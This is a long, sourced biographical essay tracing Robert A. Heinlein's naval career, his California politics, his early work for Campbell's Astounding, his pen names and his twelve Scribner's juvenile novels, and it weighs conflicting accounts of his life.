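# Robert A. Heinlein: his career from naval officer to dean of science fiction

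## What did Heinlein do before he became a writer?

Robert A. Heinlein (1907–1988) was an American science fiction writer who wrote *Starship Troopers*, *Stranger in a Strange Land* and *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. He was the senior figure in his field for decades, and admirers called him its dean. Writing was his third career. The US Navy trained him as an officer and retired him with tuberculosis in 1934. He then spent four years in California politics, and in 1939 he sold his first story to a pulp magazine. Pulps were cheap fiction magazines printed on rough paper, and they paid writers about one cent a word at the time. He later moved on to better-paying magazines, novels for teenagers, a Hollywood film and eventually bestsellers. Four of his novels won the Hugo Award, which is voted on each year by members of Worldcon, the World Science Fiction Convention. The Science Fiction Writers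 of America made him its first Grand Master, an honour for a lifetime's work.

### Annapolis

Heinlein grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, one of an accountant's seven children. His family could not afford college, so he aimed for a military academy. In January 1924, at sixteen and still in high school, he lied about his age to join the Missouri National Guard, according to The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein's Brief Career in the Missouri National Guard*. He also needed a political sponsor to enter the Naval Academy in Annapolis, so he lobbied Senator James A. Reed. Reed later told him that a hundred letters of recommendation had come in, fifty for Heinlein and fifty for all the other candidates. The Pendergast machine, the Democratic organisation that dominated Kansas City, also backed him. His older brother Rex was already a midshipman, which was an obstacle because the rules discouraged two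 members of a family from attending at once. Heinlein studied mathematics and physics at the local junior college while he waited, and reported to Annapolis on 15 June 1925.

The Academy had by then added electrical engineering, radio and aeronautics to its older courses in tactics and naval history, which suited Heinlein because he was good at mathematics. He graduated in June 1929, 20th in a class of 243. He stood fifth on academic marks alone, but demerits for discipline lowered his rank. He also won trophies with the épée in 1927 and 1928.

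Accounts of how Heinlein got on with the other midshipmen differ a little, though they could easily all be true. Rule and Rule's *Robert and Rex Ivar Heinlein at the Naval Academy* quotes the class yearbook, which credited him with an "uncanny ability to do those things which to others seem impossible". Richardson writes in *A Space Cadet in the U.S. Navy*, a National Archives blog account of Heinlein's service, that many classmates expected him to end up designing aeroplanes for the Navy. But PJ Media's *20 Things You Might Not Know About Robert A. Heinlein* (2014), which draws on his biographer William Patterson, describes him as a rustic from out West who was not particularly popular and made no great effort to fit in.

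### The *Lexington* and the rangekeepers

Heinlein's first ship as an ensign was the USS *Lexington*, a recently built aircraft carrier, on which he served from July 1929 to June 1932. The Navy was still working out how to use carriers, and it experimented in large exercises called Fleet Problems, in which two imaginary fleets, Black and Blue, practised capturing ports and striking targets with carrier aircraft. Heinlein took part in four of them, Fleet Problems X to XIII, handling radio communications between the ship and its squadrons in the air.

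Fleet Problem XIII, in 1932, mattered most. By Richardson's account, it exposed how vulnerable ships were to air attack. Admiral Harry Yarnell argued afterwards that the Navy needed half a dozen carriers to shield its fleets in the Pacific, and that without them bases in Hawaii and the Philippines would be increasingly at risk. The Depression left no money to build the carriers.

Besides training exercises, the *Lexington* did relief work. In the winter of 1929–30, a drought drained the reservoir that supplied Tacoma, Washington, with hydroelectric power, and the ship powered the city's grid from its generators until mid-January. In 1931 it carried medical staff and supplies to Nicaragua after an earthquake killed nearly 2,000 people in Managua.

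Ernest King, who went on to command the whole US fleet in the Second World War, captained the ship for part of this time. He once ordered the deck lights on during an exercise so that aircraft could see to take off, and the observers reprimanded him for it. Heinlein saw King lose his temper and left an account of it, which Schiffer Books' *A Blankety Blank Drill* presents as a portrait of King.

In April 1930 the Navy sent Heinlein on temporary duty to the Ford Instrument Company on Long Island, New York. The company made rangekeepers, mechanical computers for aiming a warship's guns. A heavy shell can spend half a minute in the air, and in that time a target making 20 knots travels more than 300 yards. Gunners therefore have to aim at where the target will be, while also allowing for their own ship's movement.

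A rangekeeper continuously calculated where to aim a ship's guns. The crew entered their own course and speed, their estimate of the enemy's course and speed, and the observed range and bearing. The machine used the two ships' motions to calculate how fast the distance between them was changing. It added up that change from moment to moment to keep the range current between sightings, which is how it got its name. It then predicted where the target would be when the shell arrived and calculated the direction and elevation for the guns. Gears, cams and shafts did all the arithmetic, representing each quantity by the angle through which a part had turned. If the shells missed, the crew corrected their estimate of the enemy's course or speed, and the machine adjusted the aim.

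Richardson calls this a unique assignment made specially for Heinlein, but PJ Media describes it as a company school where he learned to run the machines that coordinated the ship's main battery. PJ Media's more ordinary version is easier to believe of an ensign less than a year out of the Academy, and it fits Patterson's description of him as a fire-control officer on the *Lexington*. Either way, he was learning to operate computers, and there is no sign that he designed any.

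Long Island was also a short ride from Greenwich Village, where Heinlein spent his free time among painters and their models. PJ Media traces the permissive communities in his later fiction to that summer, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The main source for all these years is Patterson's authorised biography, *Robert A. Heinlein: In Dialogue with His Century*. Walton (2010), in *Patterson Heinlein biography*, complained that small errors riddle the book. One example comes from that summer: Patterson guessed that Heinlein "would naturally have met" the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay in the Village, when Millay was at home upstate. In the comments below Walton's piece, Patterson conceded that he had confused two of Churchill's speeches and wrongly placed a mass killing of civilians on Iwo Jima, while defenders pointed to more than a hundred pages of notes supporting the statements about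 Heinlein himself. The biography seems dependable on what Heinlein did and when, but much less so on the history around him or where Patterson is guessing.

Heinlein showed an interest in both fiction and spaceflight while serving on the *Lexington*. In 1930 he wrote a twelve-page short story, "Weekend Watch", for the ship's newsletter; the Heinlein Archive's *OPUS Lists* mark it as never published. Early in 1931 he became member number 22 of the American Interplanetary Society, which rocket enthusiasts had founded in New York the year before. Patterson, quoted in Classics of Science Fiction's *"Requiem" by Robert A. Heinlein*, writes that Heinlein's Navy acquaintances thought him "something of a 'goof'" for joining. The first bulletin he received included a French engineer's forecast that people might fly to the Moon and back by 1946.

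### Tuberculosis

In March 1932 Heinlein applied to train as a pilot, and the Navy turned him down because of his eyesight. In June it promoted him to lieutenant (junior grade), one step above ensign, though some accounts put the promotion in 1931. By the middle of the year he had moved to the destroyer USS *Roper*, a far smaller ship than the *Lexington*. The *Roper* rolled constantly, which kept him seasick much of the time.

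On 7 September 1932, Heinlein entered the naval hospital in San Diego with an ailment that the doctors could not identify. They discharged him after a week, but he was back in December. The illness, which they had first put down to motion sickness, turned out to be pulmonary tuberculosis. The Navy accepted that he had caught it through his service in the tropics and moved him to Fitzsimons General Hospital in Colorado. During his months in bed he designed a waterbed, a version of which appeared years later in *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

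On 1 August 1934 the Navy retired Heinlein, then twenty-seven, as a lieutenant (junior grade) with a disability rating of 100%. He had been a commissioned officer for a little over five years, nearly two of them as a patient or an invalid. Within a week of Pearl Harbor he asked to return to active duty, but the Navy refused, citing his medical record, and he spent the war as a civilian engineer. He drew on his time as an officer for the rest of his life, most openly in *Space Cadet* and *Starship Troopers*.

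### EPIC

Heinlein settled in Los Angeles with a pension that did not cover his expenses. He enrolled at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for graduate work in mathematics and physics but soon gave it up. He may have left because of poor health, though *Robert Anson Heinlein*, Patterson's short biography for The Heinlein Society, says he left for politics. He also tried real estate sales and silver mining, but neither made him a living.

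Heinlein's politics were those of Upton Sinclair, a socialist and famous novelist who had won the Democratic nomination for governor of California in 1934 with a programme called End Poverty in California, or EPIC. The cost of unemployment relief was threatening to bankrupt the state. Sinclair proposed public works and a state takeover of idle farms and factories, where the unemployed would grow food and make goods to use themselves and exchange with one another. Time wrote that autumn that no politician since William Jennings Bryan had "so horrified and outraged the Vested Interests". The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst called the plan Ipecac, after the drug that induces vomiting.

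Heinlein had been out of the Navy for three months when Sinclair lost in November. EPIC survived as a movement inside the Democratic Party, and Heinlein stayed with it. He became deputy publisher of its newspaper, *EPIC News*, and sat on the party's central committees for Los Angeles County and the state. In the 1930s he was well to the left of most Democrats, which may surprise readers who know him from the later novels.

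Heinlein's politics got him into trouble with the Navy. In April 1935 he published a satirical article attacking local judges, police and school board members for silencing dissident views, and he signed it with his rank as a retired officer. This was a mistake because retired officers were still subject to the Navy's disciplinary code, the Articles for the Government of the Navy. After an investigation, the Secretary of the Navy admonished him. Richardson mentions no further penalty, and the admonishment did not put Heinlein off politics.

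### The 1938 primary

In 1938 he ran for office himself, seeking the 59th Assembly District's seat in the lower house of the state legislature. The district included Hollywood. Charles Lyon, the Republican incumbent, beat him in the Democratic primary in August, so Heinlein never reached the November general election. The Heinlein Society says only that he "lost to the Republican incumbent", which sounds as if he lost in November.

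California allowed this under a system called cross-filing, which let a candidate enter other parties' primaries as well as his own. The ballot did not show which party he belonged to, so an incumbent with a familiar name could win both major nominations and effectively secure the election by the end of the summer. Frank C. Jordan, the Republican Secretary of State, won both nominations that same day. Wikipedia's *1938 California Secretary of State election* shows him taking 90.34% of the vote in November, with a Communist as his nearest opponent.

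There was one safeguard. A candidate who lost his own party's primary could not accept another party's nomination. In Jordan (1938), *Statement of Vote*, the official count of the primary, a state senate candidate in Fresno named Percy Church leads the Democratic column by more than 2,000 votes, with a footnote disqualifying him because he had lost the Republican contest by 290. Lyon therefore had to win twice on 30 August, and he did:

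| Candidate | Republican primary | Democratic primary |
|---|---|---|
| Charles W. Lyon | 6,244 | 5,618 |
| Murray M. Chotiner | 4,265 | – |
| Kurt A. Voigt | 716 | – |
| James Card Redditt | 169 | – |
| Robert A. Heinlein | – | 5,190 |

Heinlein lost the Democratic nomination to Lyon by 428 votes out of the 10,808 cast for the two men. He would have won if 215 of Lyon's Democratic voters had switched to him. *Speaker Charles Lyon* (Vassar, 2012) confirms that Lyon held both parties' nominations and ran unopposed in November.

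The margin makes Heinlein look closer to the Assembly than he probably was. If he had won in August, he would still have had to face Lyon again with Republicans voting too, and Lyon had just received 11,862 votes across the two ballots. The district was conservative, and Heinlein was running from the left. Still, candidates with EPIC ties could win that year. Sheridan Downey, Sinclair's running mate in 1934, beat a sitting senator in the Democratic primary and then won the seat, according to Wikipedia's *1938 United States Senate election in California*.

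Patterson treats the defeat as a pivotal event of Heinlein's adult life. Heinlein made further attempts to influence the state party, without success, and decided to leave politics. By the autumn of 1938 he was thirty-one and broke, with a wife to support and a mortgage on a house in Laurel Canyon. He had noticed that the science fiction pulps were expanding and that several were running contests to find new writers.

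## How did he become the leading writer of Astounding?

### *For Us, the Living*

Heinlein wrote a novel before he tried writing for the pulp magazines. *For Us, the Living*, which he worked on in 1938 and 1939, is a utopian novel like Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, in which a man of the author's own time wakes up in the future and its inhabitants explain their society to him. Heinlein's hero, Perry Nelson, dies in a car crash in 1939 and wakes up in 2086. By then the United States pays every citizen enough to live on comfortably, people wear clothes only when they want to, and the authorities treat violence as an illness. When Perry punches his lover's former boyfriend, he has to choose between psychiatric treatment and banishment to Coventry, a reservation for people who refuse to follow the rules. He chooses treatment, which includes long lectures on history and economics, one of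 them with an algebraic formula.

Macmillan and Random House both rejected the book, and Heinlein put it away in June 1939, according to Fourmilab. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Heinlein, Robert A* describes it as probably unpublishable in 1938, partly because so many of its opinions were unacceptable in America at the time. Late in life, Heinlein and his third wife, Virginia, destroyed every copy they knew of. A researcher found another, and Scribner published it after both had died.

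Heinlein never tried to sell the novel again, but he reused its ideas, which sold much better one at a time in stories with plots. In "Coventry" (1940), a man punches someone and faces the same choice as in the novel, but he picks banishment. The preacher Nehemiah Scudder, who fails to take over the country in the novel, succeeds in the later stories and sets up a religious dictatorship. Classics of Science Fiction's *For Us, The Living by Robert A. Heinlein* (2022) also traces "The Roads Must Roll" and *Beyond This Horizon* back to the manuscript.

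### "Life-Line"

On 1 April 1939 Heinlein began typing a short story on paper left over from his failed 1938 campaign. "Life-Line" is about Hugo Pinero, who invents a machine that can tell when a person will die. Pinero thinks of a life as a single object stretched out through time. His machine sends a signal along it and picks up the echo from the far end. The life insurance companies take him to court, and when that fails, the head of one of them has him murdered, on the date Pinero had predicted for his own death.

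Heinlein finished the story in four days. On 10 April he posted it to John W. Campbell, who edited both Astounding and a new fantasy magazine, Unknown. Heinlein told Campbell he was not sure which magazine it suited. Campbell accepted it for Astounding on 19 April at one cent a word, or $70, and the cheque came on the 24th.

Heinlein liked to tell a different version, which his widow repeats in Baen's *In the Beginning*, a chapter of his letters. In it, a pulp magazine had advertised $50 for the best story by a beginner, and he wrote "Life-Line" for the contest, decided it was too good for that magazine and sent it to Campbell instead.

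The magazine was Thrilling Wonder Stories, and it seems to have prompted Heinlein. But its announcement only invited amateurs to submit stories and promised to try to print one of them in each issue. The magazine paid about half a cent a word, so "Life-Line" would have earned around $35 there. The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Becomes A Professional Writer* includes a passage from Patterson's biography that puts both "prize" and "contest" in quotation marks and notes that the pay was below the usual penny a word. Heinlein's covering letter to Campbell mentions no contest, and the earliest known telling of the $50 version dates from 1985. He probably answered a call for new writers and then sent the story where the pay was better, and the $50 prize was added to the account later. He was still willing to sell to Thrilling Wonder, which turned down another of his early stories, "Let There Be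 Light", according to Classics of Science Fiction's *"Let There Be Light" by Robert A. Heinlein*.

"Life-Line" appeared in the August 1939 issue and came second in the Analytical Laboratory, the magazine's monthly reader poll, behind a story by Lester del Rey. That was good for a beginner, but Classics of Science Fiction found only two readers' letters that mentioned the story. The young Isaac Asimov was more impressed than most, and in a letter printed in April 1940 he ranked it second among all the stories of 1939. Heinlein's second story, "Misfit", came last in the poll for November 1939. By the time "Life-Line" reached the newsstands, Heinlein had sent Campbell half a dozen more stories, and Campbell had rejected them.

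### Working with Campbell

Campbell was three years younger than Heinlein and had a degree in physics. He had been a popular pulp writer until the publisher Street & Smith put him in charge of Astounding in 1937. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* describes him as determined to raise the standard of writing and thinking in the magazines. He handed out story ideas freely, and Asimov always said that Campbell had at least helped to formulate his Three Laws of Robotics.

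Campbell's taste for serious subjects had limits. In August 1939 he paid $310 for "If This Goes On—", about a revolt against the religious dictatorship that Scudder founded. He wrote that it deserved the magazine's 25% bonus for unusually good work, but begged Heinlein not to send anything else on that theme, because this story would need "a lot of careful rewording and shifting of emphasis".

In January 1940 Campbell asked whether Heinlein would be willing to write up someone else's ideas. Heinlein replied a month later with "Blowups Happen", in which the engineers of a uranium power plant crack under the strain of knowing what a mistake would do. He had meant to have a friend at Ernest Lawrence's radiation laboratory in Berkeley check the physics, but he sent the story off unchecked because the field was moving so fast that new discoveries might overtake it. For *Sixth Column*, which ran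 from January to March 1941, Campbell supplied the plot of his own unpublished novella "All". Asian conquerors occupy the United States but leave religion alone, so the resistance founds a fake church and passes off its new weapons as miracles.

Heinlein and Campbell argued about editing. Heinlein complained that Campbell's blurbs gave away the point of a story, and that Campbell had "damn near ruined" the ending of "Requiem" by adding four lines.

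By February 1940 Heinlein had paid off the mortgage that had driven him to write, and that summer he went to New York to meet Campbell. Panshin, in *Heinlein and the Golden Age*, describes the meeting as "an all-out war" beneath the good manners, which Heinlein won by making it clear that he would write what he wanted, when he wanted. Heinlein did set those terms, but the letters are long, joking and affectionate, and show little sign of a war. Campbell did feel that he had lost leverage. He told a fellow editor, Frederik Pohl, that to get a story he first had to think of something Heinlein might like, such as a swimming pool, and then persuade him to pay for it by writing a story instead of building it himself.

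### Who makes the roads roll?

Campbell explained what he valued in these stories in *Introduction*, which he wrote for a collection of them in 1949. A writer can rely on readers to picture a taxi in New York, but for a taxi in Luna City the writer has to supply both the machines and the customs of the people who use them. H. G. Wells would spend a couple of chapters on description first, but by the 1940s readers would not put up with that. Campbell argued that Heinlein was one of the first to find a way round the problem, and gave "The Roads Must Roll" (June 1940) as his example.

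The story takes place in 1970. Oil has run short, private cars are gone, and Americans live spread out along moving roads, which are giant solar-powered conveyor belts. Panshin points out that the belts came from Wells. But Heinlein opens in the middle of a meeting, with a man demanding, "Who makes the roads roll?" From this question, the reader learns that the roads move, that keeping them moving takes labour, and that the labourers want something in return.

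In "The Roads Must Roll," the engineers hold ranks and train at a United States Academy of Transport, so the reader gathers that the country depends on its roads as it might on a navy. The rebellious technicians believe that the people who do the most vital work should be in charge, a theory they take from a 1930 treatise called *Concerning Function*. Classics of Science Fiction's *"The Roads Must Roll" by Robert A. Heinlein* (2022) reports a search that found no trace of this book, so Heinlein probably invented it. The theory comes up because the technicians are about to stop the roads over it, and the chief engineer has to decide what to do about them.

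Campbell had bought the story and was helping to sell it again, so he was bound to praise it. Panshin, who thought little of "Life-Line", is also impressed by it, but he dates the full method to "Magic, Inc.", which Unknown ran that September. In it, a thug walks into a building merchant's shop and asks, "Whose spells are you using, buddy?" Magic is an ordinary regulated trade with its own protection rackets. Panshin says Heinlein explains nothing directly in this story, so readers have to assemble the world from hints. So many later science fiction writers adopted the technique that it is now hard to notice.

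### The Future History

Several of these stories shared a world. The solar screens that power the roads in "The Roads Must Roll" are the invention in "Let There Be Light", and "Blowups Happen" briefly mentions both stories and "Requiem", in which an old man who made Moon travel possible finally gets there himself. To keep the stories consistent, Heinlein drew up a chart of future years and hung it on his wall. He said he took the idea from the novelist Sinclair Lewis, who reportedly kept maps and files on his imaginary state of Winnemac. The Heinlein Society's *Robert A. Heinlein, his works* (2003) dates the first version of the chart to August 1939, while Panshin dates it to early 1940. Heinlein kept adding to it, so both may be partly right.

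Campbell began calling the series the Future History in February 1941, and in May he printed the chart. Anyone could still enjoy a single story on its own, but regular readers could now see where each one fell and what happened in between. Passing mentions of old characters or inventions also became small rewards for having read the earlier issues. Readers could look forward to stories that Heinlein had planned but not yet written. He never wrote some of them, and he disliked Scudder too much to write the story of his rise.

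The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the outline "an extraordinarily acute idea" for keeping loyal readers attached to otherwise separate stories. Many writers later built their own timelines, including Poul Anderson and Larry Niven.

In July 1941, less than two years after "Life-Line", Heinlein was guest of honour at the third Worldcon, in Denver. His speech, "The Discovery of the Future", made the argument behind the chart. He told his listeners that every custom and institution around them would disappear, most of them within their lifetimes. His examples included England, the United States, the Baptist Church, monogamy and the motor car.

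### Five other names

Heinlein published so much that he needed to publish under more than one name. By Panshin's count, he wrote three short novels, four novelettes and seven short stories in his first year.

| Name | What he used it for | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Anson MacDonald | Astounding stories outside the Future History, such as *Sixth Column* and "By His Bootstraps" | His middle name; the surname is in dispute |
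| Lyle Monroe | Mostly stories that Campbell had rejected, for cheaper magazines | His mother's family |
| Caleb Saunders | "Elsewhen" | Perhaps Caleb Laning, his best friend at Annapolis |
| John Riverside | "The Unpleasant Profession of Jonathan Hoag" | Probably Riverside, California |
| Simon York | His only detective story | Unknown |

MacDonald was the maiden name of Heinlein's then-wife, Leslyn, and Panshin assumes he took the pen name from her. The Heinlein Society says Campbell, who liked all things Scottish, picked it before he knew her maiden name. That would be quite a coincidence, but the society's account is more credible because Patterson, who knew the correspondence well, reviewed it.

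Heinlein published most of the Future History under his own name and used pen names for other work, which let Campbell print two of his stories in one issue. In October 1941, "By His Bootstraps", which he wrote as MacDonald, was beating "Common Sense", which appeared under his own name, in the readers' poll. Campbell thought "Bootstraps", about a man who keeps meeting himself through time travel, was magnificent, but Heinlein called it "cotton candy".

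His pen names also protected his price. By November 1940 Campbell was paying him a cent and a quarter a word. On 13 February 1941 Campbell raised the rate to a cent and a half, provided that neither "Heinlein" nor "MacDonald" appeared in any other science fiction or fantasy magazine, and that Heinlein kept quiet about the deal. A story the length of "Life-Line" would now earn him $105 instead of $70. Campbell added that if anyone offered more, Heinlein should take it, because no magazine could afford such rates for long. Heinlein agreed, but kept the right to sell his leftover early stories elsewhere as Lyle Monroe. He called them "stinkeroos" and preferred to sell them to editors he disliked.

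### The first rejection

Heinlein had warned Campbell in November 1940, and again the following February, that he would quit once the rejections started. He did not want Campbell to buy weak stories out of friendship, and he wanted to leave while he was still successful.

In mid-1941 Campbell rejected Heinlein's story "Creation Took Eight Days", about aliens who live in the stratosphere and are so far beyond humans that they barely notice us. They catch a man who is investigating them and keep him as a pet. When the manuscript came back, Heinlein spent a day taking photographs and then started digging a swimming pool. He had retired from writing but did not tell Campbell, who kept writing to him as usual. Heinlein explained on 6 September. He was the most popular writer in the leading magazine and believed he was the best paid in the field, so he asked Campbell, "Where is there for me to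 go but down?"

Campbell lost Heinlein when he badly needed stories. Astounding had just moved to a larger format that used about 70% more material, and he had nothing by Heinlein in stock. He still defended the rejection. He argued that the story began with bathyspheres, vanishing men and the Navy, so readers would expect a fight and a solution, but the ending gave them "the right answer to the wrong question".

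Heinlein had given in the day before Campbell wrote this. On 16 September he offered to add more clues to the early pages and keep the ending. He also suggested going back to his working title, "Goldfish Bowl", which gives away the ending. He had been retired for a few weeks, or a couple of months at most.

Pride was part of the reason. Heinlein had just sold the last of his old rejects, and he told Campbell that, apart from this one story, he had sold every word he had written since he started trying to write for money. That was true only if he didn't count his unsold novel *For Us, the Living*.

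Later that month he found the subject for a new serial, *Beyond This Horizon*. He imagined a world that had solved its economic and political problems and asked what its people would do with the power to direct human heredity. He finished it on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

### Philadelphia

When Heinlein asked to return to active duty, he offered to teach or do public relations, since seasickness ruled out service at sea, according to Richardson. The Navy's doctors refused him because they worried that men who had recovered from tuberculosis might infect other sailors. He later tried to join the Merchant Marine and had an operation to qualify. The surgeon botched the operation, and the repairs went on into the 1950s, according to The Heinlein Society's *Robert A. Heinlein, the person* (2003).

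Albert Scoles, a friend from the Navy, ran the Materials Laboratory at Philadelphia's Naval Air Experimental Station and was keen to hire Heinlein as a civilian engineer. Heinlein started in May 1942 and stayed until the war ended. Leslyn worked there too, according to *How the Giants of Science Fiction Helped America's World War II Effort* (2018). So did Asimov, as a chemist, and L. Sprague de Camp, another of Campbell's regular writers.

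In his memoirs, quoted by Cipher Mysteries, de Camp scorned a published claim that three science fiction writers working at the same naval laboratory had designed a space suit. He wrote that the nearest any of them came was when he saw another engineer test a contractor's suit in a pressure chamber. De Camp's projects included windscreen de-icers, oxygen regulators and hydraulic valves. Heinlein described his own work as "the necessary tedium of aviation engineering".

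He had published almost thirty stories by 1942, but the job kept him from publishing any fiction from 1943 to 1946.

In the last weeks of the war he wrote two letters formally urging the Navy to take up space exploration. The first got no further than the Materials Laboratory. The second went up through the naval hierarchy to President Truman's cabinet. There, by Patterson's account, somebody asked the officer sponsoring it whether the spaceships could take off from the deck of a ship, and the proposal went no further. Patterson concludes that this is how space ended up with the Air Force, but the fate of one letter seems too little to explain that.

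## What did he write for young readers, and why did it end with Starship Troopers?

### Out of the pulps

After the war, Heinlein wanted readers beyond the pulps. In 1946 he told his agent, Lurton Blassingame, that a series of books for boys would best serve his "own propaganda purposes." He presumably meant propaganda for space travel, since he had just failed to interest the government in it by letter. He also tried writing for the slicks, the mass-circulation magazines printed on glossy paper, which paid far more than Astounding.

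The Saturday Evening Post, one of the biggest glossy magazines, published Heinlein's "The Green Hills of Earth" on 8 February 1947 and three more of his stories within a year. The first is about Rhysling, a blind songwriter who travels from planet to planet and dies repairing a ship's reactor. It belongs to the Future History series, but Post readers could follow a story about homesickness without knowing the series' timeline.

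The film *Destination Moon* (1950), directed by Irving Pichel, was loosely based on Heinlein's first book for boys, *Rocket Ship Galileo*. Heinlein co-wrote the script and served as technical adviser. The book is about three teenagers who find Nazis on the Moon, whereas the film's drama comes from an engineering problem, as its adult crew burn too much fuel while landing and have to strip the ship to get home.

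Heinlein was pleased with the result, according to *What Starship Troopers Author Robert A. Heinlein Thought Of His Hollywood Experiences* (Seibold, 2026). He found screenwriting very stressful but enjoyed seeing the finished picture. His television work in the 1960s was miserable. Seibold takes these remarks from a 1994 issue of *Cinefantastique*, published six years after Heinlein died. Heinlein's only other film credit of the period was *Project Moonbase* (1953).

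### Twelve books for Scribner's

Heinlein's work on books for boys lasted much longer than his film work. Publishers called novels for teenagers juveniles, and he prepared for his first by studying the popular boys' series of the day. At least one publisher turned down *Rocket Ship Galileo* because a trip to the Moon was "too far out". By September 1946, Blassingame had reported that Alice Dalgliesh, who edited books for young readers at Charles Scribner's Sons, liked the draft. Blassingame had also shown her a list of possible sequels. The series was Heinlein's idea, although Baen's *Coming of Age in a Dangerous Galaxy* describes Scribner's as asking him for it.

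*Galileo* came out in May 1947, and Scribner's published one juvenile a year until 1958:

| Year | Title | Story |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | *Rocket Ship Galileo* | Three boys and a physicist fly to the Moon |
| 1948 | *Space Cadet* | A recruit trains for an interplanetary peacekeeping force |
| 1949 | *Red Planet* | Two schoolboys warn Martian colonists about a plot |
| 1950 | *Farmer in the Sky* | Settlers try to farm one of Jupiter's moons |
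| 1951 | *Between Planets* | War between Earth and Venus catches a student in the middle |
| 1952 | *The Rolling Stones* | A family tours the solar system in a second-hand ship |
| 1953 | *Starman Jones* | A runaway farm boy learns to navigate a starship |
| 1954 | *The Star Beast* | A boy's enormous pet turns out to have powerful relatives |
| 1955 | *Tunnel in the Sky* | Students on a survival test lose their way home |
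| 1956 | *Time for the Stars* | Telepathic twins keep a starship in touch with Earth |
| 1957 | *Citizen of the Galaxy* | A slave boy finds out who he is |
| 1958 | *Have Space Suit—Will Travel* | A boy wins a used space suit and ends up in another galaxy |

The books share no characters and don't form a strict sequence, but the settings move steadily outwards, from a backyard rocket to the stars.

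The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers *Galileo* the only one of the twelve in the pre-war style, with its three chums, home-made spaceship and Nazi villains. The heroes' backgrounds were less conventional. *Robert Heinlein writes letters to editors and librarians* (Holbo, 2017) discusses a 1946 letter in which Heinlein described the boys' ancestry to Blassingame: one is Scotch-English, one is German, and the third, Morrie Abrams, is Jewish.

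*Space Cadet* turned his years at Annapolis into science fiction. According to the Encyclopedia, he came fully into his own as a writer for teenagers with *Red Planet*. A company on Earth runs the Martian colony, and its administrator secretly plans to save money by cancelling the colonists' yearly migration away from the deadly winter. Jim Marlowe and his friend Frank find out because Jim's Martian pet, Willis, can repeat any conversation he overhears. The boys run away from boarding school and skate home along the frozen canals to warn their parents, and the colonists eventually declare independence. This plot depends on the climate of Mars and on who governs the colony, whereas the Nazis in *Galileo* would have fit any adventure story of the 1940s.

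### Guns on Mars

Dalgliesh rejected *Red Planet* when Heinlein first submitted it in 1949. Her tone infuriated him, and on 4 March he wrote to Blassingame about it. *Archives for February 2013* (2013) quotes the letter and says he had every right to be angry.

Heinlein and Scribner's argued over guns in *Red Planet* and over the sex of Willis, Jim's Martian pet. Heinlein's colonists, including teenagers, carry weapons. In his original text the colony's doctor, MacRae, argues that adults and older children should be free to carry handguns without government restriction. Scribner's had that speech changed. Jim calls Willis "he", but bouncers like Willis are the young of the intelligent Martians, and Heinlein had worked out how they reproduce in more detail than a children's editor wanted. Scribner's also softened the ending, in which Willis has to leave Jim to become an adult Martian. Heinlein's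 version makes clear that this will take forty years, so Jim will be middle-aged before he sees his friend again.

Heinlein made the changes, and the full text did not appear until 1989, the year after his death. He and Dalgliesh went on quarrelling almost every year about what was suitable for children. Both had good reasons to put up with it. Scribner's was a highly respectable firm, and by Heinlein's account, Dalgliesh once told him that his books had kept her department from losing money.

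### Thorby's education

*Citizen of the Galaxy* best shows what Heinlein was doing in these books. It opens at a slave auction, where a beggar named Baslim buys a frightened, filthy boy, Thorby, for next to nothing. Baslim frees him and teaches him languages, mathematics and how to memorise long messages. Thorby also learns where to beg, whom to bribe and how to avoid the police. He realises only gradually that Baslim is a spy gathering evidence on the slave trade. The Encyclopedia points out many links to Rudyard Kipling's *Kim*, another novel about a street boy drawn into spying.

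When the police close in, Baslim kills himself, and Thorby escapes to a ship of the Free Traders, who adopt him because they owe Baslim a debt. Their ships are independent of every government, but life on board follows strict rules about rank, kinship and marriage. Thorby keeps giving offence without knowing why. Margaret Mader, an anthropologist travelling with the ship, explains that the customs hold a small, isolated people together and keep them from marrying close relatives. The Traders' freedom as a people depends on each of them obeying these rules. Thorby sees how harsh the rules can be when he grows close to a girl he may not marry and the elders send her to another ship.

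He also gets a job using a computer to aim the ship's missiles at raiders, a later version of Heinlein's work with rangekeepers on the *Lexington*. The job gives him a skill and a place in the crew, but it requires him to kill people.

The Traders hand Thorby over to the Hegemonic Guard, the military force Baslim had served. The Guard works out that he is the missing heir to a huge company on Earth. There, seemingly helpful relatives ask him to sign documents. He won't sign what he doesn't understand, so he has to learn about shares, proxies and lawyers. He comes to suspect that some of the company's ships end up with slavers. After winning control of the company, he would like to return to the Guard, but he stays at the company because he can do more against slavery there.

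Thorby enters each of these worlds as an outsider, so he has a reason to ask the questions readers would ask. He usually breaks a rule before he learns its purpose. Heinlein had used a similar method in the Astounding stories, but here the hero needs the information as badly as the reader does. The ending is unusual for an adventure story because Thorby is left with a lot of paperwork. *Duty and Dystopia* (2019), a review of the novel, praises its lessons about the duties of a citizen and compares them to medicine in a spoonful of sugar.

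### Are these his best books?

The Encyclopedia ranks *Starman Jones*, *The Star Beast* and the last three Scribner's titles among the best science fiction ever written for young readers, and calls them arguably Heinlein's finest works. It praises their pace and shape, and their relative freedom from the bad-tempered lecturing that was starting to appear in his fiction for adults.

This view has some merit. Heinlein loved to explain things, and a teenage hero who knows very little gives him a good reason to do so. Thorby can also be wrong, or get conflicting advice from people he respects, which happens less often to the all-knowing older men in Heinlein's later novels. Adults read the juveniles too. Astounding serialised *Citizen of the Galaxy*, and *Have Space Suit—Will Travel* was a Hugo nominee in 1959 before it won a children's book award in Oklahoma. The case is weaker for the earliest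 books, and even the Encyclopedia finds *Starman Jones* relentlessly educational.

Writers still read Heinlein's novels for young readers. In August 2026, after the film of Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary* had come out, Seibold (2026), in *Andy Weir Thinks This '50s Sci-Fi Book Was Ahead Of Its Time*, recommended *Tunnel in the Sky* because of Weir's enthusiasm for it. Weir's comments dated from 2015. In Lightspeed's interview *Andy Weir*, he calls the book one of his favourite Heinlein novels and says he loves a story of people against nature. He also told Penguin that it was the one book he would take if he were stranded on Mars.

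Weir told Lightspeed that the hero of *Tunnel in the Sky* is black. Heinlein never states this but leaves three or four clues. Weir believes that publishers would have sold the book only to black readers if Heinlein had been explicit, and that he used clues to get around them. Weir is guessing at the motive, but his guess fits the care Heinlein took over the boys in *Galileo*.

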